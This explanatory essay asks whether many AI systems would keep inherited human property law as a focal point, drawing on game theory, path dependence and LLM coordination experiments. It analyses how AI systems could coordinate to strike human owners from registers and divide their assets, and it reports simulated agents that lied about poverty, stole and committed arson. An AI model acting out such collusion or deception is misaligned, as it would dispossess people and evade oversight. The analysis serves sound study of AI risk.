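# Inherited human law as the default coordination point for many AI systems

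## The question and the ideas it rests on

Economists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether people could keep their property in an economy that AI systems run. In the case they dispute, no human works any more, and people live on rent from their land and dividends from their company shares. A great many AI systems produce nearly everything of value, and if enough of them acted together, they could take the land and shares. Why might they leave this property with its human owners?

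One answer is that AI systems would need rules among themselves about who owns what and which promises are binding, and could use the existing human legal order. Each system would follow it because it expected the others to. On this view, human ownership would survive as part of that order even if the AI systems had no use for people and did not care about them. People's deeds and share certificates would only have to be recorded in the same registers as everyone else's.

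Daniel Filan (2026), in episode 48 of his podcast AXRP, discussed the details with Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories. They imagine a year like 2100. For some decades AI systems were better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so the two worked side by side, and the AI systems came to hold wages, shares and contracts under human law. Then human labour lost its value. People still own land, ordinary companies, computing firms and even the firms that build AI systems, though not the systems themselves. Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* calls these people "pure rentiers", meaning that they live entirely off what they own. By then, he expects, AI systems will be "stuck with" the property system that descends from human society. He would give rights to wages, shares and contracts only to AI systems with fairly consistent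 goals across many situations, which he thinks rules out the models of early 2026.

### Coordination games and focal points

Explaining how a group of very capable agents could get stuck with an arrangement takes a little game theory. A coordination game is a situation in which each party does best by choosing what the others choose, and more than one shared choice would work. The usual example is driving, where left and right are both fine as long as everybody picks the same side. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party gains by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. Everyone driving on the left is one equilibrium, and everyone driving on the right is another.

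Suppose two AI systems, A and B, trade with each other. Each can deal under inherited human law or under an AI-only order. Inherited human law is the property, contract and court system in force when AI systems become economically important, including its record of who owns what. An AI-only order is a system of rights that AI systems recognise among themselves and that gives humans no standing. The payoffs in each cell are only illustrative, with A's listed first.

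| | B uses inherited human law | B uses the AI-only order |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses inherited human law** | 8, 8 | 2, 2 |
| **A uses the AI-only order** | 2, 2 | 10, 10 |

Two systems under different legal orders can hardly trade because neither accepts the other's property titles, so each gets only 2. If both move to the AI-only order, each gets 10, because they have divided up what humans used to own. Both orders are still equilibria. A system that expects its partner to stay with human law gets 8 by staying and 2 by leaving, so it stays, even though both would get more by moving together.

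Suppose A thinks there is a probability *p* that B will use human law. A's expected payoff is then 8*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from staying and 2*p* + 10(1 − *p*) from switching. Staying is better whenever *p* is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent. A's best move therefore depends on its guess about B, and B's depends on its guess about A, so the payoffs alone do not determine what either should do.

The economist Thomas Schelling proposed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that something outside the payoffs usually determines which equilibrium people choose. In his best-known puzzle, two strangers must meet in New York without having agreed on a place. Schelling told the magazine Region Focus (2005) that he designed the exercise to find out whether people could coordinate without communicating. They can do so through a focal point, an option that stands out to all parties, though not necessarily on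 merit, so that each expects the others to choose it. The game theorist Roger Myerson explains in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009) that anything in the players' surroundings or history that draws their attention to one equilibrium can lead them to expect it, which makes it rational to play. In the table, history favours the top left corner. Two systems that have traded under human law for decades each have good grounds for a *p* close to 1.

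History can also hold people in a bad equilibrium. Myerson imagines two islands whose inhabitants pair off every day. If both members of a pair are friendly, they get 50 each, and if both are aggressive, they get 20 each. People on one island expect friendliness and people on the other expect aggression, but the islands are otherwise identical. Someone on the aggressive island who is friendly alone gets 0 instead of 20. To escape, the islanders have to change their expectations together, and Myerson thinks that takes a leader whom they all recognise.

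This is only partly reassuring for a human owner. Schelling's strangers cannot communicate, but AI systems presumably could, and nothing in the table prevents them from agreeing to switch to the AI-only order at a set time. Anyone who expects them to keep following human law has to identify some other obstacle to a joint move.

The philosopher David Lewis, drawing on Schelling, used coordination games to define convention. In such a game, a convention is an equilibrium that people follow because they expect others to follow it. Lewis's full definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out, is stricter. It requires that everyone conform to some regularity and expect everyone else to, and that everyone have roughly the same preferences over the possible outcomes. Everyone must also want general conformity, provided that at least all but one conform, and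 the same must be true of some rival regularity if people had settled on that one instead. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Philosophers have attacked nearly every clause, yet *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still describes the account as arguably the received view.

As set out in the table, inherited human law passes Lewis's test for a convention. But the clause about a rival regularity should bother a human owner, because if existing law is a convention among AI systems, then by definition some other arrangement could have served the same purpose for them.

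### Ownership is not quite like driving

David Hume treated property as a convention more than two centuries before Lewis. He argued that people leave each other's possessions alone, without needing a contract, because each sees that this serves him if the others do the same. But two people who want the same field will not both be happy with any rule for who gets it, as motorists can be with a rule that everyone keeps left. The economist Robert Sugden made this objection to Lewis, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Where possessors stand firm and latecomers give way, each party would still prefer that the other always gave way, so the pattern can be an equilibrium without meeting Lewis's definition.

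AI systems choosing a legal order mostly want to match one another, but parties settling who holds a particular asset have conflicting interests. Myerson models this conflict as a game between two players near an asset worth 99. Each can claim it or defer. A lone claimant gets the 99 and the other player gets nothing. If both claim, they fight and each loses 1. In one equilibrium, player 1 claims and player 2 defers, which Myerson interprets as player 1 owning the asset. The reverse is also an equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, which represents unclear ownership, each player claims with a probability of 99 per cent, and they fight so often that each can expect zero.

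Player 2 defers because she would lose 1 by claiming the asset and nothing by deferring, whether or not she thinks player 1 deserves it. Myerson concludes that a shared idea of justice can govern the behaviour of entirely selfish players just by leading them to expect the same equilibrium.

The model stops working, however, if player 1 is a human and player 2 is a powerful AI system. The AI system defers only if a fight would leave it worse off than walking away. If it would win easily, claiming is its best move whatever the human does, so the human's ownership is no longer an equilibrium. A focal point can't change this, because it can only select among equilibria. Something else has to deter the AI system, and the obvious candidate is the other AI systems, which might refuse to deal with one that takes human property or begin to fear for their own holdings. The argument about human property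 is therefore mostly about relations among AI systems.

### Three claims that can come apart

The argument that people would keep their land because AI systems need rules depends on three separate claims: AI systems would want some law, they would choose inherited human law, and humans would remain owners under it. Each claim can be true while the next is false, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

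Assadi treats War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921, as a test of what happens when a state abolishes property. In his conversation with Filan, he says that industrial output fell by 80 per cent, urban wages by about two thirds and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. Russia was fighting a civil war at the time, so the policy cannot account for all of the decline. It is still decent evidence that a complex economy needs secure property, and therefore that AI systems would want some law. It is much weaker evidence about idle owners, because the Bolsheviks took farms and factories from people who were producing things with them. Filan doubts that AI systems would have the same reason to protect humans who produce nothing.

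AI systems could also want law without adopting human law. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that two AI systems can agree on which property belongs to each of them without also agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to humans. It adds that AI systems need not regard one of their peers as a thief for taking human property, just as nobody thinks a farmer is a thief for collecting eggs from his hens.

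AI systems could also keep human law, including its courts and registers, and people could still lose their property under it. *On Owning Galaxies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the possibility that an advanced AI system would get people to sign everything away in a legally binding form. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Dos Capital* that if AI systems are allowed to own capital, they will end up with all of it, even if everyone keeps respecting human titles, because the best returns will go to them. People could also lose their property through legislation. Assadi asks why the other 49 American states do not seize Alaska's wealth, roughly a trillion dollars, when they could do so lawfully by amending the constitution. His answer is that the seizure would wreck trust in property everywhere, but the example also shows that existing law already contains a procedure for taking everything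 a minority owns.

### From uploads to the present dispute

The economist Robin Hanson was the first to make this argument, and he applied it to uploads, software copies of particular human brains that could work fast and copy themselves. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) asked what would stop uploads from defaulting on their loans and seizing everyone else's capital. He compared this to short people rising up tonight and killing tall people. Most societies contain groups that could take over by force if they coordinated, but such revolts are rare, partly because the victors would have to fear further revolts. Violence is more common, he added, between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their owners. So he wanted uploads to live and work among ordinary people, and to lend and sell to each other through the same institutions they use with humans. A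 footnote extends the point to any AI system capable of wanting to revolt.

By 2009 this had become a general preference for shared law over shared values, and Hanson titled a blog post "Prefer Law to Values". Commenters kept asking about extermination. Hanson replied the next day, in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, that he saw no more reason for robots to exterminate people than for people now to exterminate retirees. His conditions were that the robots stay well integrated into society, gain power gradually and peacefully, and respect the common law at every step. These conditions are demanding, and much of the later disagreement is over whether they would hold.

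In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers argued that a powerful AI with the wrong values would mean disaster. Hanson answered in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that people already live at peace with foreigners whose values they do not share, through trade, contracts, law and treaties. The other side only has to know what equilibrium behaviour to expect and speak a language we can translate. The comparison is weaker than Hanson makes it sound, because foreigners are about as capable as we are and lose something when trade stops. In a later reply, *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson recommends strictly enforcing retirement and bequest contracts, in the hope that our successors would not dare break a practice that so many of their own arrangements depended on. He grants that this would not work in every scenario.

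Katja Grace, a researcher who had doubted Hanson's claim, came to accept part of it and restated it in a way that relies less on human nature. In her version, law is a large majority's standing commitment to side with whoever is under attack. Such a majority, she argues, is hard to turn against its own rule, whether or not its members are human.

The dispute revived in 2025 and 2026, as AI systems began to look like plausible economic actors. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein hold the position closest to Hanson's. In the *Virginia Law Review*, they argue that rights to make contracts, hold property and sue would let AI systems and humans trade in small repeated deals, and so escape a standoff in which each side gains by striking first (Salib and Goldstein 2026). Their proposal relies on AI systems still wanting to buy human labour. Assadi drops that assumption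 and argues that property would protect people who have nothing left to sell. Filan accepts that AI systems would want property rights but doubts that they would include humans. Yudkowsky and Soares deny in their supplement that they would. *On Owning Galaxies* goes further, arguing that property has always rested on force and will pass to whoever has the most force. Mowshowitz expects AI systems to coordinate at some point on taking what humans own while respecting what AI systems own.

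In a comment on *On Owning Galaxies*, Scott Alexander defended the survival of property as one possible future, but on grounds that don't involve a coordination game. He argued that if developers succeed in making AI systems follow their specifications, those systems will go on obeying the law as a good employee would, and nobody will have time to replace the economic order. In that future, people keep their shares because the AI systems do as they are told.

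### What the argument takes for granted

Hanson and Assadi intend their argument for AI systems that have no particular fondness for people. Assadi applies it even to a paperclip maximiser, the stock example of an AI with an alien goal. Such a system might like to own the world and turn it into paperclips, but if revolution is risky and it cannot win alone, it may do better to get a job and buy paperclips with its wages. Assadi also denies that respect for property comes from human instinct. Hunter-gatherer bands make a skilled hunter share his kill, first through ridicule and as a last resort through murder, so the same human nature has supported very different rules. This removes one reason to think that only humans could keep to a property system, but it is not evidence that AI systems would adopt ours.

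The argument requires several AI systems, none of them able to dominate alone. Assadi says that if only one agent matters, there is no coordination problem and no other agent to draw the wrong lesson from a theft. In the scenarios he is answering, such an agent would most likely come from a runaway loop of AI improving its own software, and he puts the chance of that loop at 5 to 10 per cent. *If Anyone Builds It* says it is hard to predict whether a single dominant AI will emerge, and adds that several systems might merge or jointly build a successor to pursue their combined goals.

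The same supplement counts any amount of machinery as one AI if it does not seriously compete with itself. By that standard, a million copies of a model working towards the same end are a single party. The copies would not need property rights against each other, so they would not have that reason to respect anyone else's.

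## What makes existing law stand out, and whether AI systems see it that way

Two AI systems that have traded under inherited human law for decades share a history that favors it as a coordination point. That history also contains plenty of other things, so human law has to stand out for the systems to coordinate on it. Legal scholars have studied how law stands out to people, mostly to explain why people follow rules that nobody is likely to enforce. Their explanation doesn't depend on respect for the law or fear of the police, so it might also apply to AI systems that have neither.

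### Law as a signpost

The law professor Richard McAdams argues in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (2000) that if a country had not settled which side of the road to use and its government told drivers to keep left, they might well do so even if everyone knew the government never enforced its announcements. The announcement would make each driver expect the others to keep left, whether or not they thought the government wise or legitimate. Similarly, if two friends lose each other in a town, and the morning paper had a front-page story about one of three places where they might meet, they will tend to go there, even though the journalist wasn't trying to help them. McAdams cites an experiment with three equally good solutions, in which a suggestion from the experimenters raised the rate of coordination from 40 to 98 per cent.

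Anyone can make a suggestion, so McAdams also has to explain why people would follow law over other suggestions. Laws get a lot of publicity, partly because people who might face a penalty have a reason to look them up. Laws also stand out because of their source. If crowds of people already endorse each of three systems of measurement, one more endorsement changes nothing unless it comes from someone plainly unlike the crowd, as the state usually is. Officials also gain a reputation. Once people notice that behaviour tends to follow what judges and legislators announce, they pay more attention to the next announcement.

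The law's publicity would matter less to AI systems, which could read an obscure proposal as easily as a statute. Its uniqueness might matter more, because there could be thousands of draft constitutions for AI systems online, all equally easy to find, but only one legal order in force.

McAdams thinks law can also coordinate people in property disputes, where somebody has to lose. He borrows an example from Schelling, in which a bystander starts directing traffic at a jammed crossing. A driver who sees the bystander wave the other car on will wait, because he now expects that car to move. A judge who rules for one of two quarrelling neighbours influences them in the same way, whether or not she can punish anyone.

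McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, tried this with 95 students. In each round, two students chose whether to stand firm or give way. If both gave way, they got a dollar each. If only one stood firm, that student got two dollars and the other got nothing, and if both stood firm, each lost a dollar. In some sessions a spinner pointed to one of the two unequal outcomes before each round, and everyone could see that it was random. With no message, the students' choices matched the outcome marked for that round 51 per cent of the time. The spinner raised this to 65 per cent. A recommendation from a fellow student raised it to 74 per cent when that student had been picked by lottery, and to 76 per cent when picked by a quiz. The difference between the last two figures is well within chance, so having earned the role through a quiz had no detectable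 further effect.

In *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, McAdams and Nadler limit the theory to situations where the parties have some common incentive to coordinate. It therefore doesn't cover a powerful AI system that would easily win a fight with a lone human owner, a case familiar from Myerson's game.

People are also less likely to follow lopsided rules. McAdams describes an experiment in which a pair's possible payoffs were 7 and 3, 5 and 5, or 3 and 7. When an arbiter recommended the same unequal split in all six rounds, more than half of the players stuck with equal shares. When the arbiter let them take turns getting the larger share, all of them ended up following the recommendation. AI systems trading with each other would resemble the players who took turns, since each would be a creditor in some deals and a debtor in others. Human titles look more like the fixed recommendation,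 because the same side gets the land every time a human rentier and an AI system contest it.

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, warn that even tiny differences in payoff can cause large coordination failures. AI systems would gain very different amounts from human law and from its alternatives, so experiments with equally good options probably overstate how well the law would coordinate them.

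In *Why some laws are obeyed, and some are almost ignored*, the economist Kaushik Basu asks why a law, which is only ink on paper, should change what anyone does. The usual answer, that the law attaches a fine, doesn't explain why the officer who is supposed to collect the fine would do so. Basu's *The republic of beliefs* therefore treats officials as players in the game too.

Conference slides by Basu give an example with two citizens, who each choose A or B, and a third player, who can be thought of as a police officer and either enforces or looks away. If the officer looks away, the citizens get 7 points each when both choose A and 2 each when both choose B. If only one chooses B, that citizen gets 8 and the other gets 1. If the officer enforces, the payoffs are the same, except that a citizen who chooses B gets 2 points less. The officer gets 1 point for enforcing, whatever the citizens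 choose. For looking away, the officer gets nothing if both citizens choose A and 2 points otherwise.

The game has two equilibria. If everyone expects enforcement, both citizens choose A, and the officer enforces because looking away would yield nothing. If everyone expects the officer to look away, both citizens choose B, and the officer gets 2 by looking away instead of 1. A law against B doesn't change these payoffs. It can change behavior only by leading people to expect the equilibrium with enforcement.

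In the economy that Assadi and Filan imagine, many of the registrars, clerks and investigators would presumably be AI systems. On Basu's account, they would uphold human titles as long as they expected traders and other officials to keep treating those titles as valid. A single registrar that struck out the human owners would achieve little, but if all the registrars came to expect each other to do so, the titles could fail without any change in the payoffs.

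That flexibility is also a weakness of the theory. In *Richard McAdams' The Expressive Powers of Law*, the law professor Eric Posner complains that game-theoretic models of social norms seemed able to explain too much, because they are better at showing that cooperation is consistent with rationality than that rationality leads to it. If AI systems one day switched to an AI-only order, a theorist could call that order a focal point just as easily as existing law.

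### A shared list of wrongs

AI systems might also have to manage without any police. In *What is Law?*, the legal scholar Hadfield and the political scientist Weingast (2012) use a model to show that a community can deter wrongdoing without a central enforcer. It does so through collective punishment, in which individuals, each acting independently, refuse to deal with someone who has done wrong. Their examples of order without a central enforcer include medieval Iceland, California during the Gold Rush and the merchants of medieval Europe.

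A boycott of this kind fails if the boycotters disagree about what counts as wrong. Suppose an AI system has ten customers, each worth 1 to it, and can gain 5 by selling them substandard computing time. It loses by cheating only if six or more customers leave. If each customer judges by a private standard, only three might see a breach and leave, and the system gains 2 overall. If all ten apply the same public rules, find a breach and leave, it loses 10 to gain 5. Leaving also means giving up a supplier, so customers are unlikely to do it if they expect to leave alone. Shared rules give them reason to expect that others will leave too.

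According to a summary on the economics site Econlib, Hadfield and Weingast think a legal order is distinguished by common knowledge and by an institution, maintained by someone, that classifies conduct as acceptable or unacceptable. The rules must be public so that scattered customers can all apply them, and general so that people can work out how they apply to new cases.

Hadfield and Weingast object that other accounts of law assume either a government able to punish or a natural taste for fairness and obeying rules. AI systems might have neither, so this model suits them better than most. It gives them a reason to keep courts even where nobody would dare to enforce a judgment by force, because traders can use the judgment to decide whom to boycott. But the mechanism works whatever the rules are. Rules that permit taking land from humans would coordinate boycotts equally well, provided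 that everyone whose help the boycott needed used them. The model is therefore good support for the claim that AI systems would want some law, but it gives no reason to think that law would protect humans' property titles.

### What a new proposal would lack

An AI-only order, in which AI systems recognise each other's rights and ignore those of humans, is easier to propose than to carry out. The payoff table for two AI systems choosing a legal order treated the AI-only order as a single option worth 10 to each, but there are many ways to divide what humans own, and different systems would favour different divisions. Three AI systems could divide just ten human assets among themselves in 3¹⁰, or 59,049, ways. Each system might prefer some of these divisions to the present one, but all three would still have to settle on the same division.

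Inherited human law already divides property among owners. Land, share and patent registers name a holder, and two AI systems that have never interacted can look up the same entry. Courts have also settled many hard cases, so if goods perish on the way to the buyer, or a supplier goes bankrupt halfway through a contract, a lawyer can usually predict who will bear the loss. An AI system could probably draft a new commercial code quickly, but trading partners would have to guess how a judge would apply it. They would also have to guess whether others would accept a new court's rulings, whereas they can check whether people complied with an established court's past judgments.

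Most of these advantages would remain even if AI systems stopped recognizing human ownership, though. The systems could keep the registers, precedents and courts, and strike out only the entries that belong to people. They would then only have to agree on how to divide what those people had owned. A simple rule, such as dividing it in proportion to what each system already owns, might be obvious enough to become a focal point itself. So the existing record protects AI systems from each other better than it protects humans from AI systems.

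### Where existing law gives no single answer

Inherited human law also consists of many legal systems. Nearly two hundred countries have their own, and some federations contain dozens more. McAdams concedes in a footnote that another source of rules can stand out more than the law because it is unique. If several local governments endorse different systems of measurement, and only one religious leader endorses any of them, people may follow the religious leader. AI systems trading across borders would face many governments, so a single well-known protocol written for AI systems might stand out more than any national code.

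Lawyers have solved some of this. Companies from different countries often agree in advance to use English or New York law, and courts generally apply the law of the place where land lies. That rule doesn't help when two authorities claim the same place. Since Cyprus was divided in 1974, a plot in the north of the island can belong to a Greek Cypriot in the Republic's records and to someone else under a title from the Turkish Cypriot authorities. An AI system that wanted to buy the plot would first have to guess which register its future buyers would trust.

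New kinds of asset may be a bigger problem. American law refuses copyright to a work with no human author, while a British statute of 1988 gave it to whoever arranged for a computer to produce the work. There is no settled law on who owns the skills an AI system learns on the job, or whether a copy of an AI system owes the original's debts. By 2100, much of the world's wealth could be in assets like these. AI systems might have to write many of the rules for them, which would give them practice at writing rules.

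### The argument from shared training

One reason to think existing law would be a focal point for AI systems, as it is for people, is that developers train language models on much the same text. This text includes vast amounts of human writing, full of statutes, judgments, contracts and stories in which taking someone's house is theft. For a model with this training, the obvious owner of a house is the person named on the deed. A rival company's model has learned from similar text, so the same answer is probably obvious to it too, and each model can infer this about the other.

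*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) states formally what this assumes. It gives each player a salience function, which scores how much each equilibrium stands out, and defines a focal point as an equilibrium with the highest score. Two players with the same function will pick the same equilibrium, once any ties are broken. If two players' functions strongly favour different equilibria, they may have no focal point in common.

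In these terms, the argument from training assumes that AI systems have much the same salience function and that inherited human law scores highest on it. They could easily share a function that favours something else, since human writing is also full of conquests, revolutions and predictions that AI systems will take everything. Developers also train their models in different ways after the initial training on human writing, which could make the functions differ.

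### Matching without talking

Aharon and colleagues tested whether language models can match each other's choices without communicating. They borrowed 28 questions that other researchers had put to about 50 people, 14 questions in Amsterdam and 14 in Nottingham. A typical question lists options such as Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. Under the "pick" instruction, the player chooses one. Under "guess", the player tries to name what a partner chose. Under "coordinate", both players score only if they choose the same thing. The researchers compared more than 20 models with the human answers and focused on seven that anyone can download: three Llama models from Meta, two Qwen models from Alibaba and two GPT-oss models from OpenAI. They asked each model every question 90 times, using three random orderings of the options.

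They scored the answers with a coordination index, which is the probability that two players drawn at random chose the same option. If *n* players answer and *m*ⱼ of them choose option *j*, the index is the sum of *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) over all options, divided by *n*(*n* − 1). Suppose ten people answer the question about the week. Six choose Saturday night, two choose Friday lunchtime, one chooses Monday morning and one chooses Sunday night. The sum is 6 × 5 + 2 × 1 = 32, and dividing by 10 × 9 gives about 0.36. Multiplying by the number of options, here five, gives a normalised index of about 1.78. Random choice would average 1, and complete agreement would score 5.

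The table gives the normalised index, averaged over the questions, for people and for two of the model families. Aharon and colleagues pooled the models' answers within each family.

| Questions and instruction | Humans | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
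| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

In the "pick" rows, people who choose what they like agree hardly more often than chance, while the models agree about twice as often as chance. When the task changes from picking to coordinating, the human score rises by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham. Llama's score rises by less than 0.3 in each case and Qwen's by 0.15. Most of the models' agreement therefore seems to come from similar habits, and rather little from reasoning about what a partner will do. This fits the argument from training quite well, since models trained on similar text should develop similar habits.

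The models agreed less when they came from different companies, and this mixed pool is the better guide to an economy of rival AI systems. With all seven models pooled, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions, but people clearly did better on the Nottingham questions under "guess" and "coordinate". Aharon and colleagues write that people stay ahead on the Nottingham questions even when a model only has to match its own family, although their scores for Llama don't support this.

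Individual questions show what went wrong. Asked to coordinate on a time of the week, people overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models mostly split between two answers. Offered a choice of winning champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing, people chose money and scored 4.33, while the models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people tended to pick 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number in the list. A prime number works well as a focal point for players who all notice it, even if it isn't the one people use. AI systems might likewise agree on a legal order that would never have occurred to the humans around them.

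Aharon and colleagues ran the GPT-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and found that more reasoning brought no clear improvement and sometimes made performance worse. The larger model often wrote an elaborate rationale and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list. These findings don't support the expectation that smarter AI systems will converge on human law simply because they can think harder about each other.

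The models did better when the researchers told them that they were from Nottingham or Amsterdam, that they had a partner from the same city, and that they should choose as a local would. On the "coordinate" task in Amsterdam, Qwen's score rose from 1.92 to 2.80 and Llama's from 2.24 to 2.59. The gains in Nottingham were smaller, but the seven models together now matched or beat people in both cities. When choosing a time of the week, they nearly always picked Saturday night. So the models know many human focal points and can use them when something in the situation prompts them to. A contract clause that names a country's law might have a similar effect, but someone has to include it.

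Models can agree with each other but not with people. When Aharon and colleagues mixed human answers with those of the larger GPT-oss model, the "coordinate" score was 0.54 below the human score in Amsterdam and 0.87 below it in Nottingham. The prompt about local culture reduced these gaps to 0.09 and 0.49. The argument from training depends on AI systems finding the human answer obvious, but this evidence suggests that they often find a different answer more obvious.

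The study's closest analogue to property is a board game in which each player assigns every disc to one of the two players. If they agree, the chosen owner gets the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. In data from an earlier experiment with students, a greedy program that claimed every disc made 37.5 points while its human opponents lost 11.1. Two such programs would lose 20.8 each. GPT-oss made 29.1 and its human opponents made 31.7, much like a cooperative program that gave each disc to whoever was closer. Telling the larger GPT-oss model to maximise its own payoff did not raise its average score. This is mildly good news for human owners, because the model mostly avoided contested claims even though a greedy player could have made more. But it was playing for points and could not talk to other models about claiming the whole board.

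### Five simulated societies

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which the company Emergence AI put ten AI agents into each of five towns for 15 days. The agents could talk, trade, steal and pass laws. Four of the towns each ran on a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four. All five began with the same roles, resources and five-article constitution, and with prohibitions on theft, violence and arson. The agents could amend the constitution if 70 per cent of them voted for a change. The proposer counted as a vote in favour, so a town of ten needed six more.

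| Town | Survivors out of 10 | Violations as a share of actions | Articles added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0% | 32 |
| Gemini | 10 | 5.3% | 12 |
| Grok | 0 | 4.6% | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 0.04% to 4.2%, depending on the model | 15 |

The Claude agents kept the rules they inherited and quickly added to them. They cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98 per cent in favour. They committed no thefts, assaults or arson, although the credit ledger showed that agents begging for credits had falsely claimed poverty 18 times. The Gemini agents also added to their constitution, but broke its laws throughout. The Grok agents were punching and robbing each other within hours, and all died within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents broke few rules, never voted on anything and also died out. The same starting law held firmly in one of the five towns.

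Where the agents legislated at all, they started from existing law. Akkil and colleagues report additions to the constitution but no wholesale replacement. The agents had strong encouragement to legislate, because their prompt directed them to the town hall as a civic duty and they could satisfy a built-in need for influence by getting proposals accepted. The prompt also listed punching and intimidation as ways to gain influence, while noting that physical violence was a crime. Some of the lawbreaking may therefore reflect how a model handles mixed instructions more than its attitude to law.

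One of the Claude town's first laws, passed within a day, was an "inaction tax" that redistributed credits from stagnant agents. The idea was not spontaneous, because the constitution already described equality as something agents maintain through contribution, and the agent who proposed the tax had the job of making idleness expensive. Still, the most law-abiding agents in the study used a lawful procedure to take from those who did nothing, which should worry anyone who hopes to live off rent.

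In the mixed town, the agents' behaviour depended partly on their neighbours. Grok agents broke the rules in 0.4 per cent of their actions, compared with 4.6 per cent when they lived only with other Grok agents. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the town's 237 violations. One of them repeatedly burned down buildings, including the home of Kade, a Claude agent that had committed no violations in the all-Claude town. Kade responded with one act of intimidation and two thefts, all against the arsonist. This slightly resembles the private punishment in Hadfield and Weingast's model, except that Kade acted alone and broke the law to do it.

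Akkil and colleagues suggest that a majority of agents that committed few violations restrained the Grok agents. But the mixed town had only three Grok agents, in three particular roles, so they are only loosely comparable to ten Grok agents in ten roles. Violations in the town also levelled off over time, which may reflect restraint or the deaths of seven of the ten agents by the end.

Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up "several times", without saying how many, and published the figures from one representative run of each. They report that each town's general character stayed the same across runs, though the numbers varied. They also used cheaper models instead of most of the companies' best ones. The large difference between the Claude and Grok towns is probably real for these models and prompts. The smaller differences are less certain. Claude's rise from zero to 0.04 per cent, for example,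 rests on three acts by one agent.

The towns also differed from the situation human owners would face. Every property holder in them was an agent, so there was no outside group to rob. The starting constitution was a page of principles with no land register or case law behind it. The agents could discuss and design new laws, but an administrator built into the simulation carried out whatever passed, so they never had to make a rival order work by themselves. In the matching games, the models couldn't discuss anything. A closer test would give agents a working register that listed idle human owners, let them negotiate in private over a replacement, and make the owners' share large enough to be worth taking.

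## Why an established order persists and how it is overturned

A legal order can stand out to every AI system as the obvious coordination point and still serve them worse than some alternative would. Whether they keep using it then depends on how hard it is to leave and how many others have to leave at the same time. Economists studied both problems long before anyone applied them to AI systems, mostly in debates about railways and typewriters.

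### How an early lead becomes permanent

More than half of the world's railway routes have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart. The economic historian Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, traces this gauge to horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle. George Stephenson had worked with those carts, and he kept their gauge when he built some of the first modern railways. Engineers have mostly preferred wider gauges ever since. But matching gauges let trains run straight from one railway to the next, so new lines nearly always copied the lines they joined. This is path dependence, the tendency of an earlier choice to persist because later choices depend on it, even where a different one would now be better.

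Paul David, another economic historian, listed three conditions that produce it. The parts of a system must fit each other, as wheels fit track. The system must become more useful as more people use it, which economists call increasing returns to adoption. Investments in it must be hard to reverse. Law meets all three. A mortgage needs a land register, a court and a bankruptcy rule that work together. A widely used form of contract is easier to sell on than an unusual one, and some leases run for 99 years.

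In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) modelled customers who arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies. The payoff from each technology depends on how many people have already adopted it.

| Previous adopters | 0 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoff from A** | 10 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 19 |
| **Payoff from B** | 4 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 31 |

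The first customer takes A because it is worth 10 to him and B is worth only 4. Each adoption makes A slightly better while B stays at 4, so every later customer takes A too. After 90 people have adopted A, it is worth 19, whereas B would have been worth 31 if they had all chosen it. Each customer chose sensibly given the earlier choices. Arthur adds that expectations about later customers can make lock-in worse.

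Inherited human law would start well ahead of any competing legal order. An AI system signing its first lease will do so under human law because no alternative exists, and that lease will give the next system another reason to do the same.

### Institutions and precedent

The economist Douglass North extended the argument to institutions in *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance* (1990). He observed that organisations grow up around a set of rules and acquire the skills that bring success under them, which gives the organisations a stake in keeping the rules. An AI system that had become very good at litigating in English courts would similarly have a stake in keeping those courts open. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, puts more weight on expectations, arguing that a shared past lets people predict each other well enough to coordinate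 without anyone directing them.

Common law courts also help an established order persist through stare decisis, the practice of following earlier decisions. Hathaway, in *Path Dependence in the Law*, argues that this makes the law path dependent in three ways: each decision raises the chance that the next one will go the same way, new doctrines have to grow out of old ones, and the order in which cases reach the courts affects the result.

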